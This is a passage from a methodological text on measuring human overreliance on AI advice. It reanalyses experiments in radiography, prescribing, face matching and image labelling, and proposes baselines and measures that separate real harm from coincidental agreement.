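Asking participants for an initial answer before they see any AI output takes less time than a second reading and gives a similar measure of their performance without the AI. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each participant received three examinations, drawn at random from 21 sets of arm and hand X-rays, and decided whether anything was wrong with the patient. For each image, participants answered first alone and again after seeing a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. At the end of the examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis and gave a final answer. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

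| Share of correct answers | Before any AI output | After the heat map | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, all participants | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong, all participants | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, 42.5% of the final answers were wrong too. There were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer matched the AI's, and a study that counted agreement would report 42.5% overreliance. But 37.7% of the answers were already wrong before participants saw anything from the AI, so the advice accounts for about five points. Accuracy fell by almost ten points among the students and about four among the qualified radiographers.

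These figures also show that comparing accuracy after right and wrong advice, as the mammography experiment did, can be misleading. Right advice raised participants' accuracy by 13 points, to 62.6%, and wrong advice lowered it by five, to 57.5%. The final accuracies differ by only five points because participants happened to start out 13 points better on the examinations that the AI got wrong. Taken alone, that gap would suggest that the AI hardly influenced anyone.

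The five-point fall is an imprecise estimate. Rainey and colleagues found significant changes in accuracy when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. The answers before and after are also hard to compare, because participants first judged single images and later judged whole examinations. A fracture may be visible from one angle and not from another, so seeing all the images together could have improved people's answers without any AI. If it did, the wrong diagnoses lowered accuracy by more than the measured five points. Participants gave an opinion after seeing all the images again, just before they saw the diagnosis, but the researchers left those answers out of the analysis. Those answers would have been a better baseline for the effect of the diagnosis, although they weren't unaided, because participants had already seen the heat maps.

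A more general problem with comparing first and second answers is that people sometimes change their minds when they look at a case again, even without advice. Researchers can measure how often this happens by asking some participants to answer twice with no advice in between.

### Whether answering first changes the response to advice

People who have to answer before seeing the AI's advice have already worked on the case and have a position to defend, both of which should make them harder to sway. But they will also notice any disagreement with the AI, which might make them doubt themselves. If these influences are strong, an initial-answer experiment measures how people treat advice after committing themselves, which may differ from how they treat advice shown from the start. Researchers can test for a difference by randomly assigning people to see the advice either from the start or only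 after answering.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rate the probability that each defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave its own rating, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. Half of the participants gave their own rating first, without the AI, and then saw the AI's, which they could confirm or modify. The others saw the AI's rating first.

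| Number of people, last case | Answered first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI | 49 | Not asked |
| Right with the AI's wrong rating on screen | 32 | 26 |
| Gave the AI's wrong rating | 10 | 15 |
| Chose "medium" | 32 | 35 |

Of the 74 people who answered first, 66% were right before they saw the AI's rating and 43% were right afterwards, but only ten (14%) ended up with the AI's rating. Many seem to have responded to the contradiction by switching to "medium", which was also wrong but did not match the AI's rating. Coincident errors usually make an agreement rate overstate the harm, but here it understates the harm, because accuracy fell by 23 points. Comparing the initial and final answers shows that fall.

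Answering first gave little protection, if any. With the AI's rating on the screen, 43% of those who had answered first were right, compared with 34% of the others. 14% of those who had answered first gave the AI's rating, compared with 20% of the others. These differences could easily be due to chance. In a larger experiment with 260 people and nine cases, three with wrong advice, 21% of those who answered first followed the AI at least once when it was wrong, compared with 24% of those who saw its advice first. About 30% of each group got all three cases with wrong advice right. Agudo and colleagues had expected a clear benefit, partly because an earlier experiment on food choices by Zana Buçinca and colleagues had found that people followed wrong advice less if they decided first.

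Because people were randomly assigned to answer before or after seeing the AI's advice, the initial answers of those who answered first can serve as a no-AI baseline for the others. On the last case, 66% of people who answered before seeing the AI were right, compared with 34% of those who saw it straight away. People changing their minds on reflection cannot explain this 32-point drop, since the comparison uses only each group's first answer.

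Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, but that conclusion depends on how they count. In one of their experiments, 86 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Each person judged 40 pairs without the AI, 40 with the AI's verdict beside the photographs, and 40 by answering first and seeing the verdict only if it disagreed with their answer. The AI was right on 37 of the 40 pairs in each set.

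Kokje and colleagues report that overreliance fell from 2.12% of all trials when the AI's verdict appeared beside the photographs to 0.9% when people answered first. Both percentages are low because few verdicts were wrong. They also measure different things, because only the 2.12% includes people who would have made the AI's mistake anyway. When people answered first, anyone whose answer matched the AI's never saw the verdict and so could not count as following it.

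| Trials on which the AI was wrong (258 in each condition) | Verdict beside the photographs | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the AI's | Not asked | 66 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | Not known | 31 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 73 | 97 |

When both conditions are counted the same way, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer on 28% of these trials if they saw the verdict immediately and on 38% if they answered first. Kokje and colleagues mention the higher total and found that people were significantly less accurate on these trials after answering first. Participants' first answers matched the AI's mistake 26% of the time. Showing the verdict immediately raised agreement about three points above that baseline, and showing it after a disagreement raised it 12 points.

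Only nine pairs of photographs had wrong verdicts, which is too few to conclude that answering first makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. Another plausible explanation, which has little to do with commitment, is that showing the AI's verdict only when it disagreed with the participant drew attention to it. The AI was right in about 64% of these disagreements, so its verdict was usually worth considering, and participants switched to it in 44% of them.

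The two papers therefore don't settle whether an initial answer makes people more or less likely to follow wrong advice. A researcher can avoid assuming either by having half the participants answer first and showing the other half the advice immediately. If both groups are equally accurate in the end, there is little reason to worry about the effect of answering first. If they aren't, the initial answers still provide a baseline for both groups.

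### When people choose whether to consult the AI

In the experiments above, the researchers decided when advice appeared. Shaw and Nave let participants decide, which makes their results harder to interpret. In the best-known problem of the type they used, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. The faulty chatbot recommended tempting wrong answers like this one.

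People who consulted the chatbot followed it about 80% of the time, yet its faulty advice lowered accuracy by only 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. If having a chatbot available makes no difference to people who don't open it, the whole loss comes from the 52.8% of problems on which people consulted it. Dividing 14.3 by 52.8 gives a loss of about 27 correct answers per 100 consultations.

In the same 100 consultations, about 80 people gave the chatbot's answer. At least 27 of them must have given up a right answer, so at most 53 would have been wrong without the chatbot, whether they made the same mistake or a different one. The 27 is a better estimate of the harm than the 80%, which is how often people gave the chatbot's answer after asking for advice.

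Comparing everyone who had access to the chatbot with everyone who didn't avoids the bias that arises because people choose when to ask, provided that the two groups were equally able to begin with. The bias affects any comparison between the problems on which people consulted the chatbot and those on which they didn't. Accuracy on the consulted problems was at most 20%, since 80% of those answers were the chatbot's wrong one, so accuracy on the others must have been at least 44% for the total to reach 31.5%. But if people ask mainly when they are stuck, they would have done worse on the consulted problems even without the chatbot, so the gap of 24 points or more doesn't measure the harm it did.

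In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people request the AI's verdict on a pair of photographs. Participants requested it on 26.5% of the trials where they had the choice, and they agreed with requested verdicts more often than with verdicts that appeared automatically. The researchers think people asked when they were unsure, which would make them more willing to accept the AI's verdict. Shaw and Nave's 80% may likewise be higher than the rate among people who receive advice without asking for it.

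### Wrong answers that replace "I don't know"

The film experiments add a third outcome to the baseline, besides right and wrong answers, because participants could always decline to answer. In the last of the five experiments, 853 people were asked about small visual details, such as the colour of a football team's kit. For about half of them, an AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. The researchers also varied whether money was at stake. The figures below are shares of all six questions, including those people declined to answer, so each column adds up to 100%.

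| | No money at stake, no AI | No money at stake, AI | Money at stake, no AI | Money at stake, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.1% | 7.2% | 27.1% | 14.3% |
| "I don't know" | 34.5% | 1.2% | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| Wrong | 38.4% | 91.6% | 33.6% | 78.6% |

With no money at stake, the AI increased wrong answers by 53 points and reduced correct answers by 20 points and "I don't know" responses by 33. These are net differences between two groups of different people, so we can't tell which individuals' answers changed. But they show that most of the additional wrong answers did not replace correct ones.

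The paper's most striking figures can't be combined in this way because they come from different experiments. The fall in "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% comes from one of the early experiments, for which the researchers report no accuracy figures. The fall in correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% is an average over the three later ones. Adding the two falls would give a 59-point rise in wrong answers, with 18 points from lost correct answers and 41 from lost abstentions, but no group of participants produced that result.

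Some of the correct answers that people lost were probably guesses. Participants who were asked what vehicle a character drives could write "a car" and be marked correct, and the researchers accepted green, brown or blue as the color of a turtle in one film. The AI's answers were more specific and usually wrong, so a person who would have written "a car" could lose the point by copying "Fiat 500". At least one of the AI's 18 stored answers, a green turtle, counted as correct under the researchers' rules. Someone who always copied the AI would therefore have scored at least 5.6% on average, close to the 7.2% that participants scored when nothing was at stake.

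Whether a lost abstention counts as overreliance depends on the definition. It is not a harmful switch, because the person had no right answer to give up. It does add to excess agreement if she gives the AI's wrong answer, which she would not have given alone. In practice, the important question is how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A doctor who admits that she doesn't know can order another test, while one who accepts a wrong diagnosis may start the wrong treatment. In a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, even a doubtful suggestion is worth trying.

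In the conditions with money at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Based on the shares in the table, the average person without the AI lost about 4 cents over the six questions, and the average person with it lost about 39 cents. Of the additional 35 cents, about 19 came from abstentions that became wrong answers and about 15 from correct answers that became wrong. Losing a correct answer cost twice as much as losing an abstention, but it happened far less often. Under these rules, an analysis limited to harmful switches would leave out slightly more than half of the additional loss.

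The researchers argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the questions were chosen so that the AI would nearly always get them wrong. But participants may still have had reason to think the AI was reliable. When gains and losses are equal, it makes sense to answer whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so participants who believed that about the AI's answers were right to give them. In the experiment that measured confidence, people playing for money rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average with the AI and 38 without it. They seem to have believed the AI's answers, which suggests that they misjudged its reliability rather than guessed recklessly. Money also made participants in this experiment somewhat more careful. They asked for the AI's help on 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake and on 5.4 when it wasn't.

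To measure this effect, a researcher has to offer "I don't know" as an option both with and without the AI, state what it is worth, and report it separately from wrong answers. If everyone has to choose an answer, people who would have abstained have to guess, even in the baseline, and some of them will guess right. When the AI persuades someone like them to answer wrongly, the researcher will count a harmful switch, even though that person gave up only a guess.

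## Separating harm from coincidence and reasonable deference

With a baseline, a researcher can calculate by subtraction both the excess agreement introduced earlier and the number of right answers lost because of the advice in each case.

excess agreement = share giving the AI's wrong answer with the advice − share giving it without

accuracy loss = share right without the advice − share right with it

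When the AI is wrong on a case with two options and everyone must choose, the share of people who answer incorrectly equals the share who give the AI's answer, because there is only one wrong option. With more options, the two shares can differ. For example, if a biography describes a physician and the AI says "professor", someone who answers "dentist" is wrong but hasn't given the AI's answer.

| Out of 100 people | Without the AI | With wrong advice | Change |
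|---|---|---|---|
| Physician (right) | 70 | 55 | −15 |
| Professor (the AI's answer) | 10 | 35 | +25 |
| Another occupation | 20 | 10 | −10 |

Excess agreement is 25 points, but the accuracy loss is 15. The other ten points come from a fall in other wrong answers, so they don't reduce accuracy. The accuracy loss can also be larger than the excess agreement when wrong advice unsettles people without convincing them, as in the last criminal case that Agudo and colleagues used. A researcher who reports only one figure will miss either the advice's influence on people's answers or its harm to their accuracy.

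### How many people the advice harmed

An accuracy loss is a net figure, so the number of people harmed can be larger. Suppose 80% of an unaided group get a case right, and 55% of a second group get it right after seeing wrong advice. If the researcher assigned people to the groups at random, about 80% of the second group would also have been right without the advice. The net loss is therefore about 25 people in every 100, but the advice harmed more than that if it also led some people to the right answer who would otherwise have been wrong.

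That would follow if the 55 people who were right all came from the 80 who would have been right anyway. But wrong advice can occasionally help. Someone about to make a careless mistake may see an obviously wrong answer, look again and get the case right. Each person helped this way cancels out one person harmed, so the group averages show neither of them.

| Out of 100 people who saw wrong advice | If it helped nobody | If it helped as many as possible |
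|---|---|---|
| Right with or without it | 55 | 35 |
| Right without it, wrong with it (harmed) | 25 | 45 |
| Wrong without it, right with it (helped) | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong with or without it | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, 80 people would have been right alone and 55 are right with the advice, so the experiment can't tell them apart. The share harmed lies somewhere between 25% and 45%, and it is exactly 25% only if the advice helped nobody. It can't exceed 45% because only 45 people ended up wrong. In general:

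fewest harmed = accuracy loss (or zero, if accuracy rose)

most harmed = share right without the advice or share wrong with it, whichever is smaller

The true value is probably near the lower limit in most experiments, since wrong advice seldom leads anyone to the right answer. It might be higher if some participants distrust the AI so much that they choose the opposite of what it recommends, which would make them right when a case has only two options.

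The upper and lower limits on the share of people harmed by wrong advice differ by at most the share who get the case wrong alone. If 95% of people are right alone and 70% are right after wrong advice, the advice harmed between 25% and 30% of people. Easy cases therefore give a more precise estimate of harm, and they also include more people whose right answers could be changed by wrong advice.

Chance widens these ranges. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a 25-point loss runs from about 12 to 38 points, and with 400 it runs from about 19 to 31.

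### Following the people who began with the right answer

Initial answers close the gap between the limits, because the researcher sees what the same person said before and after the advice (though answering first may itself change how people respond). Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this into a measure called relative self-reliance:

relative self-reliance = trials that began right and stayed right after wrong advice ÷ all trials that began right and then had wrong advice

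If participants begin with the right answer on 50 wrong-advice trials and keep it on 35, their relative self-reliance is 70%. The other 30% of trials are harmful switches. A companion measure, relative AI reliance, is the share of trials on which people switch to the right answer when they began with a wrong one and received right advice.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out trials on which the person's first answer agrees with the advice. If she keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she changes it, it is doubtful whether the change has anything to do with reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* follows the same rule, so only four of the eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers count. This is partly why the researchers gave each participant 120 trials.

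The rule means relative self-reliance can't include some of the harm from wrong advice. Someone whose first answer matches the AI's wrong answer might have caught the mistake on a second look if the AI hadn't confirmed it. The measure also leaves out people who switch from one wrong answer to another, so a researcher using more than two answer options should count those trials separately.

In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered, saw the AI's verdict and could then revise their answer. About half of them also saw which words had influenced the verdict. The AI was right 86% of the time in general, but the researchers picked reviews on which it was right only half the time.

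| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Right first answers kept after wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |

The third row casts doubt on the researchers' view that the 71.9% was a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Without explanations, people gave up 28.1% of their right answers for wrong advice and 29.6% of their wrong answers for right advice. They changed their minds about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, which is what we would expect from people who usually stick with their first answer and can't tell good advice from bad. With explanations, the two rates were 30.5% and 38.9%, which is some sign that people could tell the difference. A high relative self-reliance score means little unless it is compared with how readily the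 same people accept good advice.

### Lucky guesses among the right answers

The hotel reviews were also so hard that many of the right first answers must have been lucky guesses. People scored 55.5% on a two-option task. The earlier correction for guessing implies that only 11% of them knew the answer and that about four in five of the right first answers were guesses. People could therefore have given up 28% of their right answers without anyone abandoning an answer they knew.

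The correction is only rough, but sorting trials by a correct first answer clearly doesn't sort them by knowledge. Asking for confidence before the advice is the most useful remedy, because it also lets the researcher separate out reasonable deference. Suppose participants know that the AI is right 75% of the time on a two-option task. The researcher looks at all first answers, right and wrong, and finds that confident ones are right 90% of the time and unconfident ones 60%. By the earlier rule of backing whoever is more often right, people should keep their confident answers and give up their unconfident ones. The trials that began right and then had wrong advice might look like this:

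| | Confident | Unconfident | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Given up after wrong advice | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Relative self-reliance | 85% | 48% | 70% |

All 60 switches were harmful, but only the 18 that went against the option with better odds suggest misplaced trust in the AI.

### Unequal numbers of eligible trials

Participants who see the same number of wrong AI answers will not have the same number of right initial answers to keep. Suppose Ann starts with the right answer on eight trials where the AI is wrong and keeps six of those answers, while Ben starts with the right answer on two and keeps neither. Their scores are 75% and 0%, which average 37.5%. Pooling their trials gives six out of ten, or 60%. The average describes how a typical person does, and the pooled figure describes how often a typical right answer is kept. But Ben's score rests on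 two trials, so it could only have been 0%, 50% or 100%. Anyone who never starts with the right answer on these trials has no score.

Comparisons between conditions can also mislead. A tutorial that teaches people a little about the task will help them get more first answers right, but they will be unsure of many of these answers. If they abandon them when given wrong advice, relative self-reliance falls even though nobody has become more gullible.

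*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* shows a subtler version. Its 46 participants decided from lists of symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They worked with two models, one of which was trained mostly on dengue cases and so overdiagnosed dengue. The researchers drew 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, even though one was 82% accurate and the other 73%. Both models therefore gave the same amount of wrong advice, but the number of eligible trials still depended on participants' first answers.

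Average relative self-reliance was 75% with the skewed model and 58% with the balanced one, which suggests that people resisted the skewed model better, but the 75% may be too high. Over time, participants working with the skewed model became more likely to answer "dengue" before they saw any advice. When the model then wrongly predicted "dengue" too, the trial counted as initial agreement and was excluded. The calculation therefore left out trials on which participants repeated a mistake they had absorbed from the model. The researchers noticed the drift because they also analysed first answers trial by trial, and anyone who uses this measure over a long session should do the same.

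The alternative measure that Casolin and colleagues describe, an odds ratio called automation bias, doesn't solve the problem. The ratio is above 1 when people give up more right answers than they keep. Its formula includes the total number of trials with the AI, eligible or not, so two experiments with identical harmful switching can get different scores. If people give up 20 right answers and keep 30, the ratio is 0.44 when those 50 trials are the whole experiment and 0.58 when the experiment includes 50 other trials.

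### Three rates from the same 27 prescriptions

The choice of denominator matters even more in Goddard's *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), which measured how often wrong advice turned doctors' right decisions into wrong ones. Twenty-six British general practitioners (GPs) read 20 short patient scenarios. For each, they typed a prescription and rated their confidence, then saw advice from a simulated computer system and could change their answer. For a patient with an infected elbow, the right advice was an antibiotic, and the wrong advice was a painkiller such as ibuprofen.

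Goddard drafted 35 scenarios, and two GPs and a pharmacist checked the answers and rated the difficulty. She kept the 20 on which they agreed most, half medium and half hard, and had two more GPs check those. She left out easy scenarios because bad advice on them might have been too obvious. For each participant, the computer randomly picked three medium and three hard scenarios to include wrong advice, so 156 of the 520 trials had wrong advice.

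GPs changed a right prescription to a wrong one 27 times.

| Denominator | Trials | Rate of right-to-wrong changes |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 520 | 5.2% |
| Trials with wrong advice | 156 | 17.3% |
| Trials with wrong advice that began right | About 79 | About 34% |

Goddard reports the first two rates, but the third is an estimate. First prescriptions were right 50.4% of the time overall, and the computer assigned the wrong advice at random, so about half of the 156 trials should have begun with a right prescription. Only the third rate describes how readily the GPs gave up a right answer. The 5.2% would have fallen if Goddard had added more scenarios with good advice, and the 17.3% would have risen if the GPs had been better at prescribing, since they would have had more right answers to lose.

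The same reasoning suggests that the GPs' first prescription was wrong in about 181 of the 364 trials where the advice was correct. They switched from a wrong prescription to a correct one 68 times, which is about 38% of those trials if correct advice prompted every switch. So these doctors, like the people judging hotel reviews, accepted good and bad advice at similar rates. Goddard reached the same conclusion using a different test. The share of correct prescriptions still rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, because 70% of the advice was correct.

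Some of the 27 changes hardly count as overruling a doctor's judgment. Goddard coded the typed answers partly by the direction of the change. A first answer that named the right drug without a dose counted as right if the GP then adopted a wrong dose from the advice, and as wrong if the GP then added the right dose. Filling in a missing dose therefore counted as a switch in either direction. Goddard also acknowledges that some GPs may have changed a right answer because they were unsure of it. GPs' average confidence was 3.8 out of 6 before the decisions they changed and 4.5 before those they kept.

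Experts agreed on the answers to the scenarios, but GPs got only half of them right. The 34% is therefore much weaker evidence about misplaced trust than it would be if nearly every GP prescribed correctly for these scenarios. Harmful changes were about as common on medium scenarios as on hard ones, but there were only 27 across the two groups, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

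### Thirty images in three sets

Besides sorting each person's trials by their initial answers, a researcher can sort the cases themselves. This doesn't require initial answers, and it shows whether people defer on the right cases. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) sorted 30 images from ImageNet-16H, the collection of noisy photographs described earlier, into three sets of ten: those on which people and the AI did about equally well, those on which the AI did better, and those on which people did better. To form the sets, they compared the AI's answer to each image with the answers of the six people who had labelled it for the original dataset.

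Each of the 180 participants had five minutes for all 30 images. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer with one click, or classify the image themselves by picking from 16 categories on a new screen that no longer showed the AI's answer. The researchers counted only accepting the answer with one click as reliance.

The study tested whether pay could reduce overreliance by comparing three schemes with the same maximum pay. The standard scheme paid 6p for each right answer. The flat bonus scheme paid 3p for each right answer, plus 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the image. The targeted bonus scheme paid 3p for each right answer, plus 6p if the participant had chosen to solve an image on which the AI's confidence was low.

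| | Accepted the AI's answer: standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus | Right answers: standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Under standard pay, people already accepted the AI's answer far more often on images where the AI was better than they were than on images where it was worse. The flat bonus cut acceptance sharply, but mostly on images where the AI was better. On images where people were better, acceptance fell by only seven points and accuracy didn't improve, while the targeted bonus raised accuracy by about seven points. A single reliance figure for all 30 images would have made the flat bonus look like the best way to reduce overreliance.

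In the second row, people accepted good advice less often but were more accurate, probably because many of them chose "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus, as some participants admitted. The selection rule implies that the AI was right on all ten of these images. If so, people who chose to solve them were right roughly 30% of the time under standard pay and 77% with the flat bonus, which is hard to explain without copying. Holstein and colleagues report that answers matching the AI's after a choice to solve rose from 17% to 45%. Some of those matches must be coincidence, since anyone who recognises an image that the AI also got right will match it. The researchers couldn't say how many because they had no unaided group.

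The third row shows why a stratum's label needs checking. Under standard pay, people accepted the AI's answer on about 22% of these images but were wrong on 50%. Most of the errors therefore came from people who chose to solve the image, who were right only about 64% of the time. "People better" meant that the AI was wrong and that no more than three of the six original labellers disagreed. Many such images are difficult for people too, especially under time pressure.

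The statistics should also be interpreted with caution. Participants finished different numbers of images, so the researchers gave more weight to people whose rates they could estimate more precisely. But their formula treats rates near 0% or 100% as very precise. Before a cap on extreme weights, someone who accepted the AI's answer on one image out of 25 would count more than six times as much as someone who accepted it on half. As a result, the reported overall acceptance rate with the flat bonus is 13.0%, lower than the rate in any of the three sets, which couldn't happen with an ordinary average.

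The tests also seem to treat these weights as extra participants. Overall accuracy was 65.3% with the targeted bonus and 64.3% with standard pay. Holstein and colleagues report a standardised difference of 0.09 and a t-value of 5.0, but with 60 people in each group, that difference gives a t-value of about 0.5. The seven-point gain on the "people better" images would give about 1.4, below the usual threshold for significance. The gain in accuracy may therefore be due to chance, although the fall in acceptance is large enough to be significant under any reasonable analysis.

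### When worse advice is worth accepting

Holstein and colleagues chose to study pay because of a simple model in which deferring to a less accurate AI can be rational. A person earns γ for a right decision and loses β for a wrong one. Solving a case costs her λ in effort, while accepting the AI's answer costs nothing. She has a probability P_H of being right if she tries, and the AI has a probability P_AI. Her expected payoffs are:

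accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

The last term is the accuracy she is willing to give up to avoid the work. Suppose a right answer pays 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving the problem takes effort worth 1p to her. She will accept an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than she is. If she would be right 80% of the time and the AI 65%, accepting its answer earns her 3.9p on average, while solving the problem herself earns 3.8p after subtracting the effort. If a right answer paid 60p, she would give up less than two percentage points of accuracy.

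A bonus for solving a case correctly can remove the distortion. In the model, this bonus is λ / P_H, or 1.25p in this example. In practice, effort is hard to price. The researchers set the flat bonus by assuming that an image takes 20 seconds to solve, but participants with that bonus went through about 27 images in five minutes, or one every 11 seconds, while nominally solving most of them.

Holstein and colleagues call this kind of deference overreliance, even when the person knows all the probabilities and makes no mistake. Whether the term fits depends on who bears the consequences of errors. If the worker bears them all, and γ and β measure what the decision is worth, then sacrificing a little accuracy to save a lot of effort is sensible. Holstein and colleagues accept that workers in low-stakes settings may legitimately prefer this trade. If someone else bears the consequences, such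 as a patient whose scan a hurried doctor barely looks at, then the doctor's pay and workload understate the harm of a mistake. Calling that overreliance is reasonable because the doctor defers more than the patient would want.

If a doctor follows wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort, that isn't evidence that she trusts the AI too much. She may know exactly how often it fails. She would then learn nothing new from a warning about AI errors, and more time per scan would probably help more. The earlier comparison of the person's accuracy with the AI's doesn't account for effort, so a researcher who uses it should keep the effort small or pay enough to make it worthwhile. Otherwise, an experiment that pays a few pence for a difficult case may mostly measure people's unwillingness to work for so little.

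### An analysis to fix in advance

The researcher should define the strata before seeing how anyone responds to the advice, using unaided answers from a pretest or separate group. For example, the researcher might divide cases at 70% and 90% unaided accuracy. Someone who chooses the cutoffs afterwards can usually find a stratum in which the advice, or a remedy for overreliance, seems to have had a striking effect.

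The plan should also divide people into groups if there is reason to expect those groups to respond differently. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with an AI's help. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes seemed to improve reliance among those who had overrated themselves but worsen it among those who had underrated themselves. In an average over everyone, the two effects would have partly cancelled out.

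The main analysis should then allow for differences between people and between cases. If 100 people each judge ten cases, the researcher has 1,000 answers but only 100 people and ten cases. Some people follow almost any advice, and some cases have an unusually tempting wrong answer. A suitable model for whether an answer is right is:

log-odds of a right answer = constant + advice + ease + (advice × ease) + person + case

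The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the model uses their logarithm so that predicted accuracy stays between 0% and 100%. "Advice" marks whether the participant saw the wrong advice, and "ease" is the case's unaided accuracy in the pretest. The term that multiplies them shows whether the advice does more damage on easier or harder cases. The last two terms let accuracy vary by person and by case. The effect of the advice should also vary by person and by case, because otherwise the model will understate the uncertainty in its results. The model handles unequal numbers of trials without special weights.

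The researcher should convert the results back into percentage points. If wrong advice divides the odds of a right answer by four on every case, accuracy falls from 95% to 83% on an easy case and from 60% to 27% on a harder one. The effect is the same size in the model, but wrong advice eliminates nearly three times as many right answers on the harder case.

If the experiment tests a remedy, the plan should also cover right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 points with one interface and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad. The confidence interval is wide. If the override rate for wrong advice is 40%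 without explanations, it could plausibly be from about 32% to 44% with them, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

Finally, the report should show results across the whole range of unaided accuracy. A chart with one point per case does this well, with unaided accuracy along the bottom and accuracy after wrong advice up the side. A table can do the same for strata. These figures are from a hypothetical experiment with five options per case:

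| Out of 100 people | Easy cases | Medium cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 94 | 80 | 45 |
| Right with wrong advice | 76 | 55 | 25 |
| Give the AI's wrong answer without it | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| Give the AI's wrong answer with it | 22 | 37 | 62 |
| Excess agreement | 19 | 29 | 37 |
| Accuracy loss | 18 | 25 | 20 |
| People harmed | 18–24 | 25–45 | 20–45 |

The agreement rate nearly triples from easy cases to hard ones, but the accuracy loss hardly changes. On easy cases, almost everyone who followed the advice gave up a right answer. On hard cases, the loss could be explained by fewer than half of the followers doing so, and many of those may have been guessing. Raees and Papangelis point out that little research has tested whether the competing measures of reliance are valid across fields. Researchers should therefore publish the counts behind a table like this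 one, so others can apply a different definition to the same data.

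## What results from selected cases say about ordinary use

Giving people wrong AI advice on cases that nearly everyone gets right without help shows how readily they give up a right answer. The results don't show how often AI errors do harm in practice, because many real errors occur on cases that people would also have got wrong by themselves.

### From a switching rate to harm per error

Suppose an experiment uses only catchable errors, meaning AI errors on cases that people get right alone, and 40% of participants switch to the AI's wrong answer. Suppose also that only 10% of the AI's errors in ordinary use are catchable. Out of 100 errors in ordinary use, ten would then be catchable, and about four of those would lead to a harmful switch. Treating the 40% as the chance that an AI error does harm would therefore overstate the harm tenfold.

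The calculation assumes that the other 90 errors do no harm. This holds only if workers would get all 90 cases wrong without the AI, and the AI's wrong answers are no worse than their own. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. If a quarter of workers would have got those 90 cases right, and half of those workers follow the AI, there are about 11 harmful switches in addition to the original four. The total of about 15 is still far below 40, but roughly three quarters of it comes from errors that the experiment left out. An AI's wrong answer can also replace an "I don't know" that would have sent the worker to a colleague, or turn a mild mistake into a dangerous one.

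The 40% figure may be too low for ordinary use. Errors on easy cases can lower people's opinion of the rest of the advice, as described earlier, so participants who see several in half an hour may start checking everything. Workers whose AI rarely fails don't have that reason to check, and more than 40% of them might follow a catchable error.

Natural errors can produce very different rates. In the quiz tournaments of *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams drawn from 23 experienced players answered each question before seeing suggestions from two AI systems, whose mistakes nobody had scripted. Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time. But this low rate can't be attributed to the errors being natural, because players could also discuss each answer, had watched the systems fail in earlier rounds, and often had a second AI to contradict the first.

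### How many real errors people would have caught

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, give a rare estimate of how many real AI errors people could catch. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sources and compared people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They excluded one source because the model got 98% of it right, used part of the rest to tune their methods, and reported results on the remaining 952 questions. The AI was wrong and people were right on 85 of these (8.9%).

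That share is low partly because the AI was usually right. It made 296 errors, so people were right on 29% of them. The share varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Questions | AI wrong | People right where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
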